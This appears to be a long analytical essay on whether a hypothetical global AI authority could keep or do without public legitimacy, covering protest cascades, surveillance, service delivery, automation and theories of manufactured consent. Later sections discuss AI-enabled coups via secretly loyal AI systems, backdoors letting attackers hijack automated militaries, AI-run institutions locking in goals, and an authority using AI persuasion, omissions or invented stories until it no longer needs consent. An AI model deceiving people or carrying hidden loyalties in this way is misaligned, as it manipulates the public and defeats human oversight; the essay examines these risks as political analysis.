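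Gimelstein's 2013 summary of *Now out of Never* lists several developments that helped people lose their fear. The Soviet Union's new openness let people hear others complain, and protesters kept their movements peaceful. Success in one country encouraged protest in the next, small concessions led to larger demands, and officials gave way. By the end, some communists were falsifying their preferences in the other direction by pretending to welcome the change.

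Protesters marched every Monday in Leipzig, East Germany. About 70,000 people came on 9 October 1989, though the city was full of armed police with orders to stop them. The police did not shoot. The crowd grew to well over 100,000 a week later and about 300,000 by the end of the month, as one would expect in a cascade.

But Kuran's theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and almost any surprising revolution can seem to confirm it. Young East Germans had also lost much of their attachment to their country by late 1988, before the crowds appeared, so the protests exposed a recent loss of belief as well as old dissent.

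The historian Stephen Kotkin argues instead, in *Uncivil Society*, that there was little organised opposition except in Poland, and that the communist establishment brought down its own system. He calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run", because it kept borrowing from the West to pay its debts. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the argument stridently revisionist and says it spoils an otherwise interesting book.

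The two explanations overlap, since a bank run is also a cascade, in which each depositor withdraws money because others are doing so. But Kuran's account implies that an AI authority should worry about how many citizens are pretending to support it, while Kotkin's implies that it should worry more about whether its officials and the governments that fund it still expect it to last.

### Whether AI surveillance would catch a cascade

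East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. In June 1989 it reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. This was a fairly good count of the people who would protest even when few others did, but it missed the hundreds of thousands who would march once others did.

AI could collect much more by analysing every message and call, and inferring private opinions from what people read, joke about and ask their chatbots. But people who know about the surveillance will also hide their views from the AI. The measurements would also have to be precise. In Kuran's example, an error of ten points in one person's threshold is the difference between predicting 10 per cent dissent and 90 per cent. A single person matters much less in a population of millions, but the authority would still need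 to know how many people had low thresholds, and those people have the most reason to be careful.

Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, doubts that anyone could predict a revolution. He argues that true preferences and thresholds are probably impossible to observe under oppression, and that even if they could be observed, the outcome would also depend on social interactions that nobody can anticipate.

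An authority might not need to predict a cascade if it could interrupt one. Suppose one person's threshold in Kuran's example drops from 20 to 10. If the authority frightens or appeases that person in time, dissent stays at 10 per cent. If it acts late, and raises another person's threshold from 50 to 60, dissent stops at 50 per cent. AI that detected new dissenters within minutes would therefore be more useful than a perfect survey of opinion.

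The best evidence that surveillance technology reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Conditions that usually make protest more likely, such as good weather, then led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of it. The study relied on news reports of mostly local protests, so it does not show how the technology would affect a national movement. It also did not measure whether people thought better of their government.

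In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the country's strict COVID-19 controls, and some called for President Xi Jinping to resign. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police trace people afterwards, and protests did not return on the same scale. The government had many more cameras than any government had in 1989, yet as well as punishing protesters, it made a concession by abandoning most of the controls within weeks.

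Propaganda can deter protest without persuading anyone. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university. Those who knew more of the government's political messages were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better able to keep control and were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that a government shows its strength by making everyone sit through dull slogans. In later experiments, he found that crude propaganda could worsen people's opinion of the government and also make them less willing to protest. An authority that used such propaganda might therefore lose legitimacy while gaining obedience.

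Detecting protests early would not have been enough to save the East German government. Its leaders knew about the Leipzig marches in advance and had armed men in place, but local officials and commanders were unwilling to order a massacre, and the Soviet Union would not intervene. Whether AI could replace people who refuse to use force is a separate question, about whether an authority can rule without people believing in its legitimacy.

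### Controlling information everywhere

Every government that has controlled information has had neighbours outside its control. An authority that controlled information worldwide would have no foreign broadcasters to block. East Germans could flee through Hungary, but this authority's opponents would have nowhere to go and no freer country to compare with their own.

But foreign media may do less harm to a regime than its censors fear. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared the two groups using surveys from the late 1980s, and found that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life under communism, probably because it entertained them. Kern later found no sign that it helped protests spread in 1989. The authority might therefore gain only a little from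 ending foreign broadcasts. It might gain more from removing every example of a different system, but no one has been able to study that.

A worldwide controller would also lose some protection. Governments often blame discontent on foreign enemies. An authority with no rival state could instead blame rogue developers or dangerous AI systems, which might work if people had seen the damage such systems could do. It would also have no borders to slow a cascade of dissent. Communist rule fell across eastern Europe in 1989 but survived in China, where the government had crushed a protest movement that June. Under a single worldwide authority, dissent in one region would be about an institution that people in every other region knew too.

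Governments can also hide their preferences, and one that wants to leave an AI authority may praise it in public until enough others have left. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) treats institutions as stabilised sets of expectations, which can be reliable for a long time and then change suddenly. If governments stayed in the authority because each expected the others to stay, a few departures could lead to many more. But there are fewer than 200 governments, so the authority could bargain with each one. Their diplomats could also sound each other out in private, unless the authority monitored them too.

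The authority would need powers that its definition does not include to control information worldwide. Licensing the most capable AI would give it influence over chatbots, but newspapers, schools and police forces belong to states. It would have to persuade or force every government, including those that might want to leave, to censor for it. A single government that allowed free discussion could supply everyone else with the censored information.

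The authority would also have trouble learning what people thought. Officials who fear punishment report what their superiors want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated grain harvests, the state took grain based on their figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. AI can bypass dishonest officials, but it still has to learn from what people say and do. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes AI worse at political control, because people who censor themselves leave less useful data. Yang adds that data from freer countries can make up for some of the loss. An authority that controlled information everywhere would have no freer countries to learn from.

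An authority could collect honest opinions in secret. The East German youth institute did this with anonymous questionnaires, whose results it kept from the public. But respondents have to trust that their answers are anonymous. The better an authority became at identifying its critics, the less reason respondents would have to answer truthfully, and the authority could mistake their caution for support.

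## Whether good services can secure lasting support

A3 also relies on good services. An authority that cured diseases, paid people an income or gave them capable AI could win support without deceiving anyone, and it would deserve some of that support.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the theory behind this kind of support. He separates two arguments for accepting a government. The input argument is that people should accept decisions because they had a say in them, and the output argument is that they should accept decisions because those decisions solve shared problems. In *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999), he ties the legitimacy of national governments to their ability to solve problems. He argues that European integration had weakened that ability and that the EU had not fully made up for the loss. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt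 adds "throughput", the openness and accountability of the process between participation and results.

An international body that nobody elects has little input legitimacy, so it has to rely heavily on output legitimacy. But Scharpf's theory is largely about normative legitimacy, and it takes evidence to show whether good results actually make people believe in a body's right to rule. Scharpf (2003) also observes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that the EU mostly avoided trouble because governments broadly agreed on its policies. An authority that overruled governments would lack that protection.

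### From benefit to belief

*When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?* (Mcloughlin, 2014) reviews research on whether better schools, clinics and water supplies make people more willing to accept a state's right to rule. Mcloughlin found no simple link. The effect depends on what people expected, whether they think the state shares services out fairly, how officials treat them, and whether they can tell who is responsible. For a service to strengthen an institution's legitimacy, then, people have to receive it, notice it, credit the right institution and judge it fair.

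Suppose 80 per cent of people receive a benefit, 40 per cent of those notice it, half of those credit the right body, and 60 per cent of those think it fair. Only about 10 per cent of the public then gets through all four stages. Delivering the benefit to everyone would raise this to just 12 per cent, because most people drop out at the later stages.

An international body can fail at each step. It seldom runs its own clinics or pays people directly, so a government that is corrupt or short of staff can stop a benefit from arriving. People may also not notice what they receive. In EU surveys around 2020, only about two in five people had heard of any EU-funded project in their area. Even people who are paid directly may not think of the money as a government benefit. In a 2008 survey of Americans analysed by the political scientist Suzanne Mettler, 44 per cent of those who received Social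 Security, the federal pension, said they had never used a government social programme.

People often credit local officials for services that outside donors fund. In the Philippines, the World Bank financed a large village development programme, and mayors had no influence over which towns took part. The political scientists Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider found that mayors claimed credit anyway, and that those in participating towns were more likely to win re-election. Labelling aid with the donor's name helps less than donors hope. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters told people in Bangladesh that the United States had paid for a health project. This slightly improved their general view of the United States but did not change their opinions of its foreign policy. It also raised their confidence in local authorities.

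Misplaced credit has one advantage for an AI authority. A president who can take credit for the authority's medicines has a reason to keep the country in it, and governments' consent matters most directly. But voters who credit the president would give the authority little support if a later president turned against it.

*Service delivery, public perceptions and state legitimacy* (Nixon and Mallett, 2017) provides the best evidence on fairness, drawing on research from eight countries affected by conflict. In five of them, researchers interviewed more than 8,000 people twice, about three years apart. Services were rarely the main influence on what people thought of their government. Ethnicity, gender, location and changes of regime mattered more, and who provided a service made little difference. Being able to complain and take part tended to improve people's views, while bad experiences,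 corruption and exclusion damaged them. Good services improved views of local government more than views of national government, but resentment at unfairness seemed to spread from local to national government. If the same pattern held for an international authority, it would get little of the credit for good services but more of the blame for unfair ones.

The same benefit can also affect support differently in different places. According to GSDRC's *Service delivery and legitimacy*, people who felt safer thought better of their government in Pakistan and Sri Lanka, but worse of it in Uganda. This matters for an authority whose main service would be safety.

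AI could strengthen some of these steps by finding everyone entitled to a payment, telling them who sent it, and answering complaints immediately. It would be harder for AI to make unfair rules acceptable.

### Satisfaction with government in China

The longest independent record of how people respond to improving services under an unelected government comes from China. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86 to 93 per cent. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44 to 70 per cent.

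Services improved greatly during those years, and health insurance coverage rose from 43 to 95 per cent of the population between 2006 and 2011. Ratings of local government rose fastest among the people the new policies were meant to help. On a four-point scale, ratings of township government rose by 0.76 among rural people with below-median incomes and by 0.42 among richer rural people. Most of the differences between income groups and regions disappeared when the researchers accounted for local social spending, roads and inequality, which suggests that people were responding to what they had received.

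Good services in one area did not protect the government's reputation in another. While insurance was expanding, the share of people who thought local officials were clean fell from 43 per cent in 2009 to 35 per cent in 2011, a year of corruption scandals and a fatal train crash. The share rose to 65 per cent by 2016, after President Xi had begun punishing officials on a large scale.

Preference falsification may have inflated the satisfaction figures. Researchers can reduce it with a list experiment, in which half the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.50 and 2.16, about 66 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view. Hickel's *Support for government in China*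 compares several such studies. An early one found trust only 4 points lower than direct questions did, while later ones put trust in, or support for, the national government or its leaders at 62 to 77 per cent. The questions and years vary, so these figures can't simply replace the 93 per cent, but the true level was probably well below it.

Fear is a weaker explanation for the trend at township level. In 2003, more than half of respondents were willing to say they were dissatisfied with their township government. To explain the trend, fear would also have to have grown most among the poor people whose services had improved most. The figures for local government are therefore better evidence than those for the centre, but they are erratic. Satisfaction with townships jumped 15 points between early 2015 and early 2016, faster than services are likely to have improved. *Long-term survey reveals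 Chinese satisfaction* (2020) notes that the sample left out migrants and that interior provinces were hard to cover.

The surveys do not show how long support would last without further improvement in living standards, which kept rising throughout. China's later slowdown provides only limited evidence. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found widespread confidence in mid-2025 despite a property slump and weaker consumer spending. But people can be confident in the economy without approving of the government, and here too respondents may not have answered honestly.

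### EU funds, foreign aid and how long credit lasts

Cornwall, in south-west England, had received EU money for Europe's poorest regions since 2000, but 56.5 per cent of its voters chose to leave the EU in 2016. *It's Not About the Money* (2020), by the economists Riccardo Crescenzi, Marco Di Cataldo and Mara Giua, reports that in Britain such money reduced support for leaving only where local job prospects had visibly improved. Italian evidence is more favourable to the EU. Giuseppe Albanese, Guglielmo Barone and Guido de Blasio compared towns just inside and just outside the most heavily funded regions, and found that those inside voted less for populist parties in 2013.

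Some foreign aid has won goodwill. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood found that the American programme against HIV and AIDS, which has paid for treatment for millions of people, improved opinion of the United States in the countries it helped. After the 2005 earthquake in northern Pakistan, foreign relief teams worked in the worst-hit villages. Tahir Andrabi and Jishnu Das found that four years later, people who lived closer to the fault line still trusted Europeans and Americans more than people farther away did. In both cases the help was large, easy to see and clearly foreign, so people were more likely than usual to notice it and credit the donors. But neither study measured whether people thought the donors had any right to govern them.

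The clearest measurement of how credit for government help fades comes from Germany. In August 2002, the river Elbe flooded and the federal government quickly provided generous relief. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the relief raised the governing party's vote in the flooded areas by 7 percentage points in the election a month later. A quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

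Help on this scale seems to have a longer effect than argument. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, 14 per cent of the effect on policy opinions remained after ten months, whereas 25 per cent of the effect of flood relief remained after three years. The comparison is loose, since one study measured opinions on a scale and the other measured votes, but it suggests that an authority would gain more from one memorable rescue than from a year of chatbot conversations. However, an AI authority would have few chances to carry out such rescues if it succeeded in its main purpose, which would be to prevent disasters.

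### Why good results stop earning support

People judge a service partly by what they have come to expect. Cunningham and colleagues warn that Chinese citizens who are used to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising. In their data on air pollution, people judged local air quality fairly accurately, but they had grown used to their city's average, even where it was bad. Their satisfaction with life depended mainly on whether the air was better or worse than that average.

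In a simple model, satisfaction with an authority equals the quality of its service minus the quality people expect, and expectations close a quarter of that gap each year. If quality improves by 2 points a year, satisfaction settles at 2 ÷ 0.25, or 8 points. If improvement then stops, satisfaction falls to 6 points after one year and below 2 after five, although the service is as good as it has ever been. Once expectations have caught up, a 5-point cut in quality lowers satisfaction to −5, even if the service is still far better than when the authority began.

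In this model, the authority has to keep improving its services just to maintain its support. Advanced AI might make that possible for decades, but some benefits have a natural limit. The WHO led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in 1977, so most people alive today have never had reason to fear the disease. The United States, which had helped pay for the campaign, still left the WHO in 2026.

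Real expectations may not adjust so completely. People who remember hunger may be grateful for food all their lives, though their grandchildren will not have that memory. Expectations also adjust downwards, so an authority whose services were consistently mediocre might face less anger than one whose services were good for 30 years and then got worse.

### Whether success can become attachment

A defender of the authority can reply that support need not depend on results forever. Mcloughlin describes the idea that a state builds up a reservoir of goodwill over time and can draw on it when it performs badly. In Easton's terms, enough specific support would eventually turn into diffuse support.

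West Germany fits this best. When Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in 1959 what they were proud of in their country, only 7 per cent of West Germans named its political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. The West German economy was booming, but people were not yet attached to their ten-year-old democracy. By 1978, the share who named political institutions had risen to 31 per cent. The system also survived hard times. During a recession in 1966 and 1967, a far-right party won seats in several state parliaments, but in 1969 it failed to enter the national one. Unemployment passed two million in the early 1980s without any serious challenge to the constitution.

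Prosperity was only one reason West Germans came to support democracy. A new generation had grown up under it, Nazism was discredited, and East Germany made communism unattractive. Voters could also punish leaders without rejecting the system. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, whom many Germans credited with the boom, lost office during the first recession, but the constitution remained in place.

Indonesia's President Suharto also had a long record of success, but it did not protect him. The official poverty rate fell from 40 per cent in 1976 to 11 per cent in 1996. A financial crisis began the next year, and the economy shrank by 13 per cent in 1998. Suharto resigned that May, after riots broke out and his ministers deserted him. Three decades of growth had not won him enough support to survive a year of crisis, though anger at his family's corruption also contributed to his fall.

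Two cases are too few to show how often success leads to attachment, but they suggest that an AI authority should let people replace its leaders. People could then respond to a failure by removing the leaders rather than withdrawing their support from the authority. An authority intent on protecting itself from removal might be reluctant to allow this.

### An experiment on AI in government

An AI authority would probably use AI to run its services, and this could change how people respond to good results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the response with 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three descriptions of how a government might work, covering tax returns, welfare claims and decisions on bail. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. One described human officials, whose work on tax and welfare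 was slow and sometimes mistaken. Another described an AI that was faster, cheaper or more consistent. The other three described the same benefits and added a problem:

- The state had lost the human expertise it needed to manage without AI (dependency).
- People could not effectively challenge a decision (contestability).
- Nobody could see how the AI reached its decisions (assessability).

After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that they were losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for the version with human officials and how much each AI version differed from it.

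| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 |

All the changes are statistically significant. Describing only the benefits raised trust by about 8 per cent of the scale's range. Adding any of the problems more than cancelled this gain, leaving trust about one point lower than with the benefits alone. People felt less in control even when they read only about the benefits. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early benefits encourage governments to use more AI, until people notice what they have given up.

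In welfare, the benefits raised trust most, by 0.67 points, and neither dependency nor contestability lowered it by a statistically significant amount. People may be more willing to accept a loss of control when they gain something definite, such as a quick payment. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers had made no prediction about differences between policy areas.

The experiment has limits. It described problems in strong terms and presented harm as already happening, so the large drops in trust show how people react to news of failure rather than to a mild warning. The situations were hypothetical, and people gave their ratings immediately. Real users might get used to AI, as they have to online banking, or might become angrier after a wrong decision about their own case. None of the situations involved an international body.

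The result on dependency still matters for the dispute over permanence. People trusted their government less when they read that it could no longer do without AI. A global AI authority that nobody could remove would create a similar dependency on a larger scale, and critics would point this out even if the authority avoided mentioning it.

### Medicine, income and access to AI

An authority that distributes benefits could produce gratitude, dependence or acceptance of its right to rule. Only acceptance gives it legitimacy, but all three might look like support in a survey. Researchers could tell them apart by looking at what people do when a rival offers the same benefit, and when the authority gives an order they dislike. Grateful people may speak well of the authority for years but see no duty to obey it. Dependent people obey while they need the benefit, and switch to the rival if its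 offer is good. People who accept the authority's right to rule obey even when they could get the benefit elsewhere.

Medicine is the service most likely to produce gratitude, because people know when they have recovered. But its value depends on trust in the provider. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Service delivery and state legitimacy* cites polio vaccination in Pakistan as a service that became a symbol in a struggle over whose rules should prevail. In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. An authority that both handed out medicines and hunted for illegal AI projects would invite the same suspicion, and one proven case of spying through a clinic could ruin the service.

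Regular income is more likely to produce a sense of entitlement. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth. In 1999, more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. When Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016 to save money, his popularity fell sharply, and he later abandoned his campaign for re-election. Alaskans valued the payment but thought of it as theirs, so it earned the governor no support. An AI authority's payments might also remind people of what they had lost. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that seeing AI as a replacement for human work makes people less satisfied with democracy. Someone who received an income because AI had taken their job might see it as compensation and feel no gratitude.

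Access to AI would probably create the most dependence. People who used an authority's AI for work, study and health would find it hard to do without, and so would their governments. But the authority would also be limiting the most capable AI, so users would know it was keeping better systems from them. The people who relied most on its AI could resent each refusal.

Dependence can still keep an institution in power. Mcloughlin cites Charles Tilly's argument that European states provided services partly to pacify people they wanted to tax for wars. A government whose hospitals ran on the authority's AI would hesitate to leave, whatever it thought of the authority's right to rule. Governments that stay for self-interested reasons will normally leave for a better offer, but an authority that licensed all the most capable AI could prevent anyone from making one.

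## Whether an authority with advanced AI would still need consent

The decay argument assumes that people who stop believing in an institution can deprive it of something it needs (C4). This seems obvious for existing international bodies, because other people pay for them and carry out their decisions, but Sommerer and colleagues began their research because they thought the claim that legitimacy matters at the international level was vague and poorly tested. Advanced AI gives another reason to doubt C4. If an authority could use it to replace the people who withdrew their support, it could stay in power even if nobody believed in its right to rule.

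### What consent supplies

An authority with advanced AI would depend on others for at least five things. The last two columns of the table are inferences from what AI can do or may soon do.

| Need | Who supplies it today | What AI could change | What the authority would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Member governments | Fees on AI use could replace members' dues | Companies that pay, and states that let it collect |
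| Staff | Officials and inspectors | AI could do most of the desk work | People to inspect sites, until robots can |
| Force | Members' soldiers and police | Drones and cyber-attacks could replace many of them | Bases, and factories to make the weapons |
| Information | Governments, companies and whistleblowers | AI could watch networks, satellite images and power use | Access to hidden sites |
| Compliance | Everyone who receives its orders | It could switch off licensed systems remotely | Some hold over states with their own chips and models |

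The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, already gets more than 90 per cent of its income from fees that people pay to register patents, trademarks and designs, so no government could close it by refusing to pay its dues. But its members still approve its budget and elect its head, so an authority would need more than its own income to become independent.

### The case that rulers will need people less

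*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general case. It argues that states serve their people partly because people vote, and perhaps even more because states cannot function without them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they rely on most people to pay taxes and obey the law voluntarily. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they still ran on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence.

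They examine three links between states and citizens. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, the government will get most of its revenue from AI and have less reason to keep workers productive. A government today cannot badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from, and its soldiers can refuse orders. Automated police and armies would remove both constraints. In Leipzig in 1989, local commanders were unwilling to order a massacre, but a government with automated forces would not need such willingness. Finally, if AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens lose the protection of human discretion and may no longer understand the rules.

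The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison, but it wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent heavily on jobs and subsidies for their citizens, so rulers who do not need their people's taxes evidently still think it worth paying to keep them content.

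Iran shows why a rentier state might still need its people's consent. The Shah had enormous oil revenues, but in late 1978 striking oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. Oil had made him less dependent on taxpayers, but he still depended on oil workers and soldiers. Rentier states therefore show what happens when a government depends less on taxpayers, but AI might also reduce its dependence on workers and soldiers.

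*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later trusts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A body that licensed the most capable AI would make the danger of exclusive access worse if it kept the best systems for itself and nobody outside could inspect them.

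*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI that could do everything humans can could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift as their staff die and successors reinterpret the rules, but AI officials need not die. The institution could also keep exact copies of an early system to consult whenever later ones disagreed about what the founders meant.

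Suppose the authority keeps nine copies, compares them every year and restores any damaged ones from the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, independently of the others, the chance that five or more are damaged in the same year is about one in 82 million, or about 1 per cent over a million years. The scheme would not protect against a hacker who altered all nine copies at once, or against a mistake in the original.

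Such an institution would avoid generational change among its officials, though not among the people it ruled. It would need consent at the beginning. In Finnveden and colleagues' scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. After that, it could operate without their agreement.

These three works argue from what AI could do, because no state has yet automated its economy, army and administration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself prove that disempowerment would be permanent. Anyone who predicts this must also explain why the available remedies would fail. For a body that states create, these include cutting off its money, electricity and chips.

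### What an international body would still need

International bodies work in countries they don't control. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly had to move its session from New York to Geneva to hear him speak. An AI authority's data centres would be much harder to move, and they would depend on their host country's grid for electricity and probably on its army for protection.

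It would also need a steady supply of chips, because chips wear out and newer ones soon outperform them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Even an authority that had automated its staff, inspections and weapons would be vulnerable to a government that could stop these deliveries. It would remain dependent as long as others could withhold any one of the five kinds of support in the table.

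An international authority would also differ from the states that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A state that automates its army faces citizens who have no army of their own, whereas an authority would face governments that were automating too. AI could make those governments less dependent on their publics. Public opinion would then matter less to the authority, but governments' consent might matter as much as ever. A few highly automated states could keep an authority in power even if most of the world's people rejected it, or abolish one that most people supported. The US withdrawals of 2026 have already shown that a government can leave international bodies without public demand.

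To escape this dependence, an authority would need its own territory, chip factories, power stations and weapons. The United States and China would have the most to lose from granting these and would probably see the danger. But they might grant them one at a time, since each step could look sensible even to governments that would have refused to take them all together. After an AI disaster, for example, members might give the authority its own chip factory so that no single country could blackmail it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition pushes states to hand more work to AI, because those that hold back fall behind.

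An authority that no longer feared mutiny because its military was automated would have to worry more about hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone could seize control of such a military through a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyber-attack. Persuading thousands of soldiers to change sides overnight is difficult, but a single software flaw might let an attacker take over thousands of identical machines.

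Its leaders would also depend on the AI itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments in which humans still hold office and vote, but AI makes most of the real decisions. An authority could reach this condition without anyone planning it. The authority might then last a very long time, but its founders or their successors would no longer be in charge.

### Persuasion until the authority can manage without it

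Losing legitimacy is less of a threat to an authority that needs less consent. Let *s* be the chance in a given year that its support collapses, and *d* the chance that such a collapse would bring it down. Its yearly risk of falling from lost support is then *s* × *d*.

If *s* is 1 per cent and the authority depends completely on others (*d* = 1), the risk is 1 per cent a year. Persuasion that halved *s* would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. If automation had lowered *d* to 0.1, the risk would be only 0.1 per cent a year, which would give the authority about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century if nothing else threatened it. The same persuasion would then reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. If *d* reached zero, losing legitimacy would not threaten the authority, even if every institution loses it sooner or later, as C3 claims.

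This changes how much A2 has to achieve. An authority that always needed consent would have to restore each new generation's belief in it, and the experiments on persuasion give little reason to expect that it could. But an authority that was becoming independent would need belief only until it had its own chips, electricity and weapons. Twenty years of regular persuasion might then be enough, even if the effect of each conversation faded within months.

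Members who wanted to keep the power to remove the authority would therefore have to protect that power while they still had it. Keeping chips, electricity and armed force in the hands of several governments would keep *d* high whatever the public believed. But it would also make the authority easier to obstruct, including by a government that wanted to build dangerous AI.

An authority that could rule by force might still prefer willing obedience. Even if AI weakened Hurd's argument that coercion is expensive, the machines and electricity needed to coerce people would still cost money. People who accepted the authority's decisions would also be less likely to try to sabotage it.

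### Whether manufactured belief counts as consent

An authority that still needed support might use AI to create it. Whether this support would be genuine consent is a moral question, and the answer does not determine how long the authority would last, because governments may keep funding a body that has misled them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, imagines a private organisation with wise leaders, unlimited money and enough military force to relieve suffering anywhere, whatever the local government wants. It has solved every practical problem of humanitarian intervention, but it is unclear whom it would answer to. If it answers to governments, it is subject to ordinary politics again. If it can ignore them, it might claim to answer to the moral consciousness of humankind, but Williams does not consider that an answer. An AI authority that no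 longer depended on its members would be in the same position.

Williams holds that a state must justify its power to each person over whom it claims authority. Someone who coerces others and also says they would be wrong to fight back owes them a reason, and superior strength is not a reason. Because a state can drill people into accepting its justification, Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the same coercive power it is supposed to justify.

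He admits it is hard to say what "produced by" means. In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he asks whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes the test as whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force.

The political theorist David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), also rejects the idea, which he traces to the sociologist Max Weber, that legitimacy is only a matter of belief. His objection concerns normative legitimacy. As *political concept legitimacy* (2021) summarises it, defining legitimacy as belief leaves it largely in the hands of the powerful, who may be able to manufacture it through public relations.

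GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists Beetham's three conditions for legitimacy: rulers must follow established rules, beliefs that rulers and ruled share must justify those rules, and the ruled must show their consent. A table in *Energy policy by beauty contests* gives the corresponding failures as breaking the rules, a gap between the rules and people's beliefs, and withdrawal of consent. Convincing people that an authority is legitimate does not satisfy the second condition, because their beliefs must justify the rules it actually has. If people think the authority may ban only dangerous AI, but its rules secretly let it ban harmless AI to protect a favoured company, it fails this condition even if nobody finds out.

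Both tests can be tried on a woman in Peru who comes to accept the authority for one of four reasons:

| What wins her over | Williams's test | Beetham's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI truthfully tells her that inspectors stopped a dangerous system | Passes if she would keep her belief after learning who told her and why | Can pass, if the authority followed its rules and she is free to refuse consent |
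| AI tells her this but leaves out two systems that inspectors missed | Depends on whether learning of the omission would change her mind | Depends on whether its real record meets the standards she shares |
| AI tells her about an attack that never happened | Fails if her belief rests on the story | The lie cannot justify its power, though something else might |
| Its medicine cures her son | Can pass, unless it used its power to remove other suppliers | Benefits may help to justify its rules, but accepting medicine does not express consent |

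Even true information can be a difficult case. If developers included it in their chatbots only because they feared losing their licences, the authority's coercive power would have helped to produce her belief. A literal reading of Williams's principle might disqualify the belief for that reason. That seems too strict, since a court that publishes honest reasons for its judgments also helps to produce its own acceptance. Asking whether the belief would survive a full explanation gives a more sensible result.

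Whether acceptance based on selective truth passes Williams's test depends on what people know about the selection. The acceptance of citizens who obeyed after the lenient audit in the earlier example passes, because they already knew how the audit worked and an explanation would tell them nothing new. Those who obeyed only because they did not know that the authority was suppressing bad reports would stop once they learned this, so their acceptance fails.

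Each test can also reveal a problem that the other misses. If an authority spends 80 years teaching people that safety matters more than having a say, its rules may match what everyone believes and so satisfy Beetham's second condition. It could still fail Williams's test if people would give up that belief once they knew how it had been taught. An authority that openly exceeded its treaty powers and honestly convinced everyone that this was necessary might pass Williams's test, but it would fail Beetham's first condition.

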